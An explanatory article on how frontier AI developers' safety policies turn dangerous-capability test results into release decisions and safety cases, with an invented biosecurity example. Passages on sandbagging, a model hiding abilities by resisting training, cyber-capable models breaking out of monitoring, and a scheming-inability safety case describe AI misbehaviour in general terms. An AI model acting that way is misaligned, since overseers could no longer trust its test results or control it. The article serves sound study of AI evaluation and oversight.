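# How frontier AI developers use dangerous-capability test results in their safety policies and safety cases

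## From a capability test to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a new model. Twelve companies had published policies on how they test for severe risks and guard against them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The dangers these policies mention most often are help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research. Developers publish many of their results in a system card (also called a model card), a document released with the model that reports its tests, safeguards and remaining risks.

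Developers need the tests because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. More training makes a model better at many things at once, including some its developers never aimed for. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic likened this to a car industry in which each new car might turn out to have a dangerous ability, such as accelerating to supersonic speed.

### One result, from threat model to system card

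The case that follows is invented, numbers included, but its steps are those of the developers' own policies.

A company has nearly finished training a language model. Its biosecurity staff already have a threat model, which describes who could use the language model to cause harm and by what steps. In theirs, someone with an undergraduate education in biology wants to produce a known pathogen. That person can find published protocols but has no experienced colleague to ask when the lab work fails for reasons the protocols don't cover. The staff worry that the language model could fill that role.

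From this the company has derived a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger protections. A model reaches this threshold if it gives such a person a substantially better chance of success. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no model. No one can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They may set people lab tasks with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. More often they give the model written questions that are easier than the real task, reasoning that a model that fails the questions would fail the real task too.

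The company starts with the less expensive test. Virologists write 100 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and other virologists answer 50 correctly on average. Before testing the model, the company sets 50 as its alert threshold, the score that prompts closer assessment (OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold"). The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They give it search tools, let it reason at length and allow several attempts at each question. They also use a helpful-only model, a variant trained not to refuse. Anthropic (2023) explained in its first policy that a model may refuse to help with a dangerous task it is able to do, so testers who count refusals as failures will underestimate its capability.

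The model gets 68 questions right. If it had got 20, the company could have ruled the threshold out, meaning it had shown that the model was below the threshold. It could then have argued that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument. The company can't make that argument with a score of 68, but it needs better evidence to rule the threshold in, meaning to show that the model has reached it. The score isn't enough because answering written questions is different from coaching a beginner through months of lab work, and the model may have seen similar questions in training.

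So the company pays for a trial in which forty students attempt a harmless piece of lab work, half with the model and half with only the internet. The trial measures uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Eleven of the twenty students with the model finish, compared with seven of the twenty without it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. After three months, the company still can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold, so its managers decide to treat it as though it has.

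That decision determines which safeguards the company uses to keep the model from causing harm. The company trains the version it will sell to refuse requests for help with pathogens. It adds a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could undo the refusals with a little further training. Outside specialists then spend several weeks red-teaming the safeguards, which means trying to get around them. They find one way through, the company closes it, and they don't find another.

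Internal review comes next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives a fair example of the process. A technical team reports to an advisory group drawn from across the company, which sends its recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. In the invented case, everyone agrees, and the company releases the model with a system card. The card's page on biology gives the score of 68, the experts' score of 50, the result of the trial, a one-sentence statement that the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and an outline of the safeguards.

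### Ability and remaining risk

In this example, the test result of 68 measures what the model can do. The red team's weeks of work are evidence about what a person could get out of the model with the safeguards on, and the company drew on that evidence when it judged the remaining risk.

OpenAI built its first policy around this difference. Its testers were to run the same evaluations on two versions of each model. To measure risk before mitigation, they would use a version with no protections and give it tailored prompts, or extra training for the relevant misuse, to approximate the worst known case. To measure risk after mitigation, they would test the model with its protections in place, again looking for the worst case. Each version received a grade of low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade after mitigation was medium or below, and could continue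 developing it only if that grade was high or below. In one of OpenAI's illustrative scenarios, a new model receives a grade of high for persuasion. The company adds mitigations that lower the grade to medium without changing the model's underlying ability, an outside audit confirms the new grade, and the company releases the model.

Developers test a model without its protections, even though no customer will use it in that form, because someone could steal the model and remove them. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that a thief could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. It therefore assigned models to safety levels based on their underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what they refused to do. To decide whether to release a model, it used a separate round of red-teaming with refusals and misuse detection switched on. For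 developers who publish their weights, the two tests are nearly the same, since anyone can remove the protections. Anthropic thought it might be difficult or impossible for a dangerous model to pass the red-teaming under those conditions.

Remaining risk also depends on facts that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people want to do the harm and whether they can buy the materials. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the example that expert advice might not be enough to produce a weapon if DNA synthesis were tightly restricted. Two developers could therefore get the same score and judge the risk differently without either making a mistake.

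### Safety cases

A developer that wants to justify a release has to explain how its test results support that decision. Other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the practice in the nuclear industry to 1965. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases for advanced AI models as a tool for both companies and governments.

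Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to lead from claims, through arguments, to evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors that ONR has since replaced, gives the example of a claim that an operator can safely restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a given number of years. Graphite bricks form the core of Britain's gas-cooled reactors, and they crack as they age. "Safely" and "current condition" are too vague to check, so the operator divides the claim into narrower ones. One might be that the control rods, which shut the reactor down, will still slide into a core with this many cracks. The evidence could be an inspection of some of the bricks, a test on a full-size rig and calculations. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, including why the cracks in the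 inspected bricks are a fair guide to the condition of the rest.

In that guide, ONR says that evidence has no value until someone links it to a claim. The same is true of the 68. If the claim is that the model gives a novice no substantial help, the 68 is evidence against it. If the claim is that the safeguards will stop a novice from getting that help, the 68 shows only why the safeguards matter, and the case depends mainly on the red team's findings. The developers' published arguments take several forms, some based on the model's inability and others on safeguards.

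Under ONR's current guide, *Safety cases*, the operator owns the safety case and is legally responsible for it, while the regulator's inspectors judge whether it is adequate. In the invented example, by contrast, the company both wrote the argument and accepted it.

### Where the policies came from

The policies grew out of a 2023 proposal by METR, then called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) called on each developer to specify what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until the protections improved. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023, with a series of AI Safety Levels loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework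 on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching one. The element common to these policies became known as an "if-then commitment", which the Carnegie Endowment paper states as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Google DeepMind's policy was the loosest of the three, since it let the company choose the mitigations case by case. All three companies have since revised their policies, and Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also provided for Risk Reports, periodic documents on the overall risk of its models that are not tied to any one release.

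### Two questions about a published score

Read literally, an if-then commitment makes a test result a trigger for halting development. Much of its appeal came from this. METR hoped that both people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature could sign up, because development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they didn't. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR said at the time that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of these abilities without constant false alarms.

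Even under the first policies, a test result did not by itself determine what the developer would do. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, the company would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, and the model was not close to the danger level, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. A year later, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates. If a model triggered an early warning at Google DeepMind, the company planned to consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which capability tests do not measure.

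Low scores can also mislead, because a model might deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's first policy mentioned this possibility for more advanced models. High scores lose their meaning once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models do so well that it no longer separates them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company in that position weighs the test result alongside other considerations, so it matters a good deal what those are and who weighs them.

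A published result may not describe the model that people use. In the invented case, the 68 belongs to a helpful-only variant working with tools that many customers won't have. Suppose the testers also made that variant from a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, five weeks before release. The model on sale has had five more weeks of training, refuses many of the questions and sits behind a filter. The 68 is probably too high for a customer, but it may be about right for a thief with the weights and some skill, or too low if people later find better ways of using the model. A model's abilities can grow after release without any change to its weights, as people find better prompts and connect new tools. Partly for that reason, Anthropic committed in 2023 to repeating its tests every three months.

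## What the developers' policies say a test result sets in motion

If a model at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had scored 68, as the invented company's model did, staff would next have consulted their employer's policy. All three companies promise to look more closely at a worrying result, but they differ in what must happen after that and in who makes the final decision.

The voluntary policies are public commitments that each company can later rewrite. None of the three policies is a law or a contract. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, as voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules.

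### OpenAI's two reports

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model at High gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. A model at Critical can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, given the right equipment, can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

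OpenAI's procedure begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that serve as proxies for the ability it is worried about, each with an indicative threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI.

The group can then do one of three things. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, red-teaming by human experts or tests by an outside organisation. If every score stayed below its indicative threshold, it may instead conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. A score of 68 against an indicative threshold of 50 would rule out the third option, so the group would probably ask for a deep dive like the trial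 with forty students.

Even then, a score alone doesn't determine the group's finding, which "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. If the group suspected that the model had seen the virology questions in training, it could discount the score of 68. It could also distrust a low score, since the policy allows but doesn't require the group to clear a model on low scores.

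OpenAI explains in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not show that it has. OpenAI also reports that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. The invented company did the same after its inconclusive trial. However, the *Preparedness Framework* contains no rule that would require OpenAI to do so again.

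For a model at High, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They also estimate the remaining risk and state the limits of their information. OpenAI expects to rely on one or more of three claims about misuse: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

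The report must also address harm that a model might do on its own initiative. One acceptable claim is that the model can't carry out the tasks needed to cause such harm without a person. An autonomy test can therefore support the case for release even after a biology or hacking test has counted against release.

This part of the procedure replaced the "before mitigation" and "after mitigation" grades in OpenAI's first policy. The company now considers rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed way to judge those safeguards, and it assesses each one separately. It also dropped the low and medium grades, which had not affected its decisions.

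After reading the Safeguards Report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

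### High and Critical

When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI's policy requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before releasing it and to protect its weights during development. A model at High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because it might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. For a model at High in self-improvement, however, the policy lists only security controls.

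At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In all three categories, the policy also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the closest any of the three current policies comes to the trigger METR proposed in 2023. It still depends on OpenAI's judgement, because the company decides whether a model is at Critical and then writes the standard for resuming development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, and it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical.

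OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work. It concluded that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The policy's text supports the objection, because the advisory group has to be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends release, but OpenAI attaches no probability, failure rate or other measure to that word.

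OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Between the two announcements, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

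OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds that month. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave a "Critical" rating to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. So the April 2025 text still governs, although OpenAI has added precautions during training that the text doesn't mention.

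### Google's rules for accepting risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, also has two tiers of threshold, but it divides them by the size of the harm. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum ability at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a lower point at which the harm could be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight.

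Google's testers run early warning evaluations for both tiers. For the Critical levels, Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below each level, so that a fast-improving model can't pass the level unnoticed between two full assessments. An alert threshold can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores, so staff may have to use judgement even to decide whether a model has reached it.

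Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the Critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards and security. If Google finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level, it may instead plan to move the alert threshold. This option is reasonable because a threshold that harmless models keep reaching soon stops being useful. However, Google decides whether the alert was false, and it also wants to release the model.

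The policy's rules for accepting the risk then depend on what the assessment found. If the model has reached none of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable for both further development and release, because it considers the model to lack the abilities to contribute much to serious harm. The rule thus applies an inability argument to every model that falls below the levels. A mistaken low result would therefore do more damage than a mistaken high one, because Google requires no further argument for release after a low result.

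If the model has reached a capability level for misuse, such as help with weapons, Google develops safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. Google must add a safety case at a Critical level but needs only the risk assessment at a Tracked level. In either case, a part of the company that Google calls "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model goes to outside users. For low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, Google can make an exception and may skip the full capability assessment.

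For misuse, none of this applies to Google's own employees, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for them. For AI research ability, the review also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. Further development depends only on the security of the model's weights. Google recommends a security level for each Critical level, but it can accept less if it judges the existing protection adequate. Its policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's instruction to halt development when a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold.

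Google acknowledges in its policy that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It doesn't say who makes these judgements or who is answerable for a release, whereas OpenAI's policy makes its chief executive answerable.

### Anthropic's fixed pairings

Anthropic used to promise more than either of them. Up to version 2.2 of its policy (May 2025), it paired thresholds with required safeguards and promised not to train or deploy models without adequate protection. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a set of protections called the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard.

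The link between a test score and a threshold was never that firm, and Anthropic loosened it further in October 2024 with version 2.0 of its policy. Anthropic had previously specified tests in advance, but the new version required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin.

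In the same revision, Anthropic changed one threshold, for a model that can copy itself, gather resources and adapt without human help, to a "checkpoint". Under the earlier policy, reaching it would have automatically triggered higher safety standards. Under the revised policy, it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first set, did not require ASL-3.

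Under version 2.2, therefore, people first had to judge whether a model was still safely below a threshold, and if they could not show that it was, Anthropic had promised to apply the safeguards. A score of 68 would have made it hard to argue that the model was far from the threshold, and Anthropic would then have been committed to ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors were doing.

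### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that obligation for future levels of ability. It now has a table of four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do great damage, and automated research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own.

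For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, continual red-teaming and security for the model weights. It expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

For automated research, Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ greatly from its own plan. It recommends that a developer at this threshold show that even users backed by a leading state, and malicious employees with the highest level of access, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically, get better at breaking its own safeguards, and publish what it finds. It adds that it can't by itself guarantee the safety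 of AI this advanced.

Each entry in the industry column calls for "a strong argument" from the developer. Anthropic specifies what the argument has to establish and which people or systems it has to cover, then lists measures the argument will probably need. It no longer prescribes a set of controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". For misaligned systems, Anthropic expects that an early argument might rest mainly on what a model can't do. As models improve, the argument would also need evidence about how they tend to behave, along with monitoring and limits on their access. Capability tests would still be part of the evidence, but no longer the main part.

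Anthropic admits that a drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies, probably with the force of regulation, decide which developers must make such an argument and whether the argument is good enough, but until those bodies exist, Anthropic assesses its own arguments.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the report must give the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the relevant threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's specialists write the draft and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what to do about development and release. The board and the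 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, receive the report and the decisions afterwards.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. In the invented case, the test result of 68 would be one piece of evidence in such an analysis and would not by itself require any new safeguard.

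### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can bring about what all of them would prefer. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever others did. But the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

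Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic gave up a binding commitment, and a comparison of the texts supports them. The old promise applied whatever competitors did. The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one or is about to can make a strong argument for safety. If even one close competitor is careless, the requirement does not apply. A close race with a careless competitor is also when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest, and an advance commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep.

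The critics can also point out that Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and whether its own and its competitors' arguments are strong. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic says the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned improvements, "are not hard commitments", though it intends not to weaken them just because it is failing to meet them.

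Anthropic's old promise was arguably weaker than it looked, because the company's board could vote to change it. Even the first policy let Anthropic replace a test that it judged too cautious and resume training. The company also revised its requirements repeatedly before 2026. In May 2025, for instance, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the threats in question did not call for it.

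Anthropic can also reply that the new policy requires it to disclose more. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small compared with that of other companies' models, and it must explain any decision to go ahead. In some cases it must submit its reasoning to outside reviewers. In April 2026 the company added that it may pause in situations the policy doesn't list, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

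These replies answer only part of the criticism. A promise that a company can revise still puts some pressure on the company to keep it, because otherwise it has to revise the text in public and explain why, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under the revised policy, Anthropic could go ahead with a model that fell short of its own recommendations for the industry without breaking or changing any rule. Disclosure can make up for that only if someone who reads the Risk Report can act on it, and the policy gives outside reviewers the right to comment but not to stop a release.

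The argument about competitors is harder to assess. It is sound if other companies would keep up their pace when one pauses, but weaker if the pause would lead governments or competitors to slow down too, which was part of the original hope for these policies. No developer has stopped for long while its competitors carried on, so both sides are relying on a prediction.

### Adjusting to competitors

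All three policies, not just Anthropic's, let a developer's commitments depend on what other companies do. They allow it to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a release would add to what already exists. Suppose a competitor has already released a model with almost no safeguards that gives novices as much help with pathogens as the invented company's model does. Someone who wanted that help could get it from the competitor, so a second release would add little danger.

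OpenAI has the most explicit conditions for lowering safeguards in response to another developer's release. It may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable protection, finds that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI attaches none of these conditions to that routine comparison.

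Google makes the comparison an ordinary part of its risk assessment. If another public model is at the same level and has weaker protections, Google may count this in favour of releasing its own. It can also accept lower security for its weights if that security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. The policy does not require Google to announce when it relies on either comparison. Like Anthropic, Google reasons that some safeguards are of little use to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

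If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, its Risk Report must describe the competition, how the comparison affected the decision, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. When a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must also make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay a release in the meantime.

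Under any of these comparisons, a single careless developer can lower the standard that several others have to meet, even if none of them ever falls below it. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the careless developer limits this effect but doesn't prevent it, because a company could give up most of its safeguards and still be slightly more protective. The comparison also depends on knowing what the competitor's model can do. A developer can test its own model with the refusals removed, but it may have only the public version of a competitor's model, which might look less capable than it is.

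### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Several other large developers published policies in 2025 that follow a similar pattern in less detail. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company could not mitigate the risk. It would hold back a model that gave significant help without making the attack possible. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework used benchmarks as a first screen, followed by a deeper assessment of any model that did well on them. Models rated high or critical required safeguards and executive review, and Microsoft promised to pause if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. Amazon promised not to deploy a model above its critical capability thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

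xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its criterion for releasing a model, as far as biological and chemical weapons were concerned, was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The number is unusually definite, but it measures how reliably a model refuses. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens could meet the limit as easily as one that knew nothing about them.

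### The three procedures compared

The table sets out the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with Anthropic's earlier rules for comparison. Most automatic consequences follow once people determine that a model has reached a threshold, and few follow from a test score alone.

| Policy | What a result triggers automatically | What it prompts people to consider | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
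| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | All results go to the Safety Advisory Group. After a finding of High, no release without sufficient safeguards. After a finding of Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. | Whether the model has crossed a threshold, whether to order a deep dive, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and what risk other companies' models already pose | The chief executive or a designated person, on the group's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
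| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | At an alert threshold, a closer assessment and a response plan. At a Critical Capability Level, a safety case before general release. If the model has reached no level, Google accepts the risk. | How near the model is to the level, whether to move the alert threshold, how well the safeguards work, the scale of the release, and competitors' models | "The appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify |
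| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | After a finding that the model has reached a threshold, the matching safeguards, with no training or deployment unless protection is adequate. | Whether the model is far enough below the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No score triggers a new safeguard. A significantly more capable public model requires a published risk analysis. Crossing the AI research threshold can bring a duty to delay, depending on competitors. | Whether the argument for safety is strong, whether the benefits justify the risk, and how competitors compare | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role |

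## How a safety case uses a capability result

When Google or OpenAI clears a model because of low test results, it relies on an inability argument, even if nobody has written it down. In a safety case, the developer writes out this argument, which lets others check what else must be true for a low score to mean the model is safe.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer might use into four types and illustrated them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who couldn't steal even an unguarded diamond. In a control argument the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument the robber is someone who doesn't steal. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the head of a security company, who says the diamond is secure. For AI, that would mean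 relying on another AI system whose judgement was at least as good as a human expert's. The researchers expected developers to move through the types in this order as models became more capable. They rated inability arguments highly for strength and practicality, but expected them to fail by the time models could do half of the mental work in a large economy, because such models would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

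### What has to be true for a low score to reassure

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks that a developer could fill in with its own results. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The threat models below that claim each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as too capable if it lets that person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers check this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text.

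If the results stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model adds no unacceptable risk. That follows only if the threat model is complete, the exercises represent the steps of a real attack, the testers elicited as much capability as an attacker could, and the model's score was in fact below that level.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the threat models that demand the least skill, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works well if attacks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people, but a model may be bad at something people find easy and good at something they find hard.

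The template also allows for kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test. The developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised this part of the template for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them. The missing argument matters because good monitoring may show that the developer would notice such an attack, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to help with one. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that the harm could come too fast for the developer to respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

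The threat model behind a safety case can leave out a way that a model could cause harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found that the company had not shown that such stealth was necessary. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty code. Both events were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage is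 enough to support their point, because ordinary checks let through a single change that did enormous damage without anyone hiding it.

The exercises can stand in for a real attack only if a model that fails them is also unable to give useful help outside the test. Goemans and colleagues propose asking experts to judge whether this is true. They also propose having non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only an internet search, to learn what score corresponds to what level of skill. However, volunteers don't have an attacker's motives. A developer in a hurry to release a model also has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, so the template calls for outsiders to check the choice of tasks.

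The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on the attacker. Light prompting may be a fair test of what a novice could get from a chat window. To match a state's hackers, testers would need to give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks, and keep going until more effort brought little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues regard training on worked examples as the best available check, because a model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the ability. They add that the model might have succeeded with more examples, or by a method the examples didn't contain. A sufficiently advanced model might also hide its abilities by resisting the training.

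The argument also has to remain true for as long as the model is in use, and the model's abilities may grow in that time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a related assumption, that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives. If abilities sometimes appear suddenly, a wide margin may offer no protection a few months later.

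All these premises have to hold. A developer that was 90% sure of each of four independent premises could be only about 66% sure of all four. To be 99.9% sure of the whole argument, it would need to be about 99.975% sure of each. If a premise is false, the test no longer gives a reason to rule out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) combined probabilities in this way for part of a case about cyber misuse. It left open whether any practical method could provide the confidence that catastrophic risks require, though it suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

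### Thirty failures in a row

A model can score below the threshold by chance. If it fails an exercise in all 30 attempts, it may still be able to succeed occasionally. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would fail 30 times in a row about 21% of the time.

Statisticians deal with this by calculating an upper bound, the success rate p at which 30 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in no more than about 9.5% of attempts.

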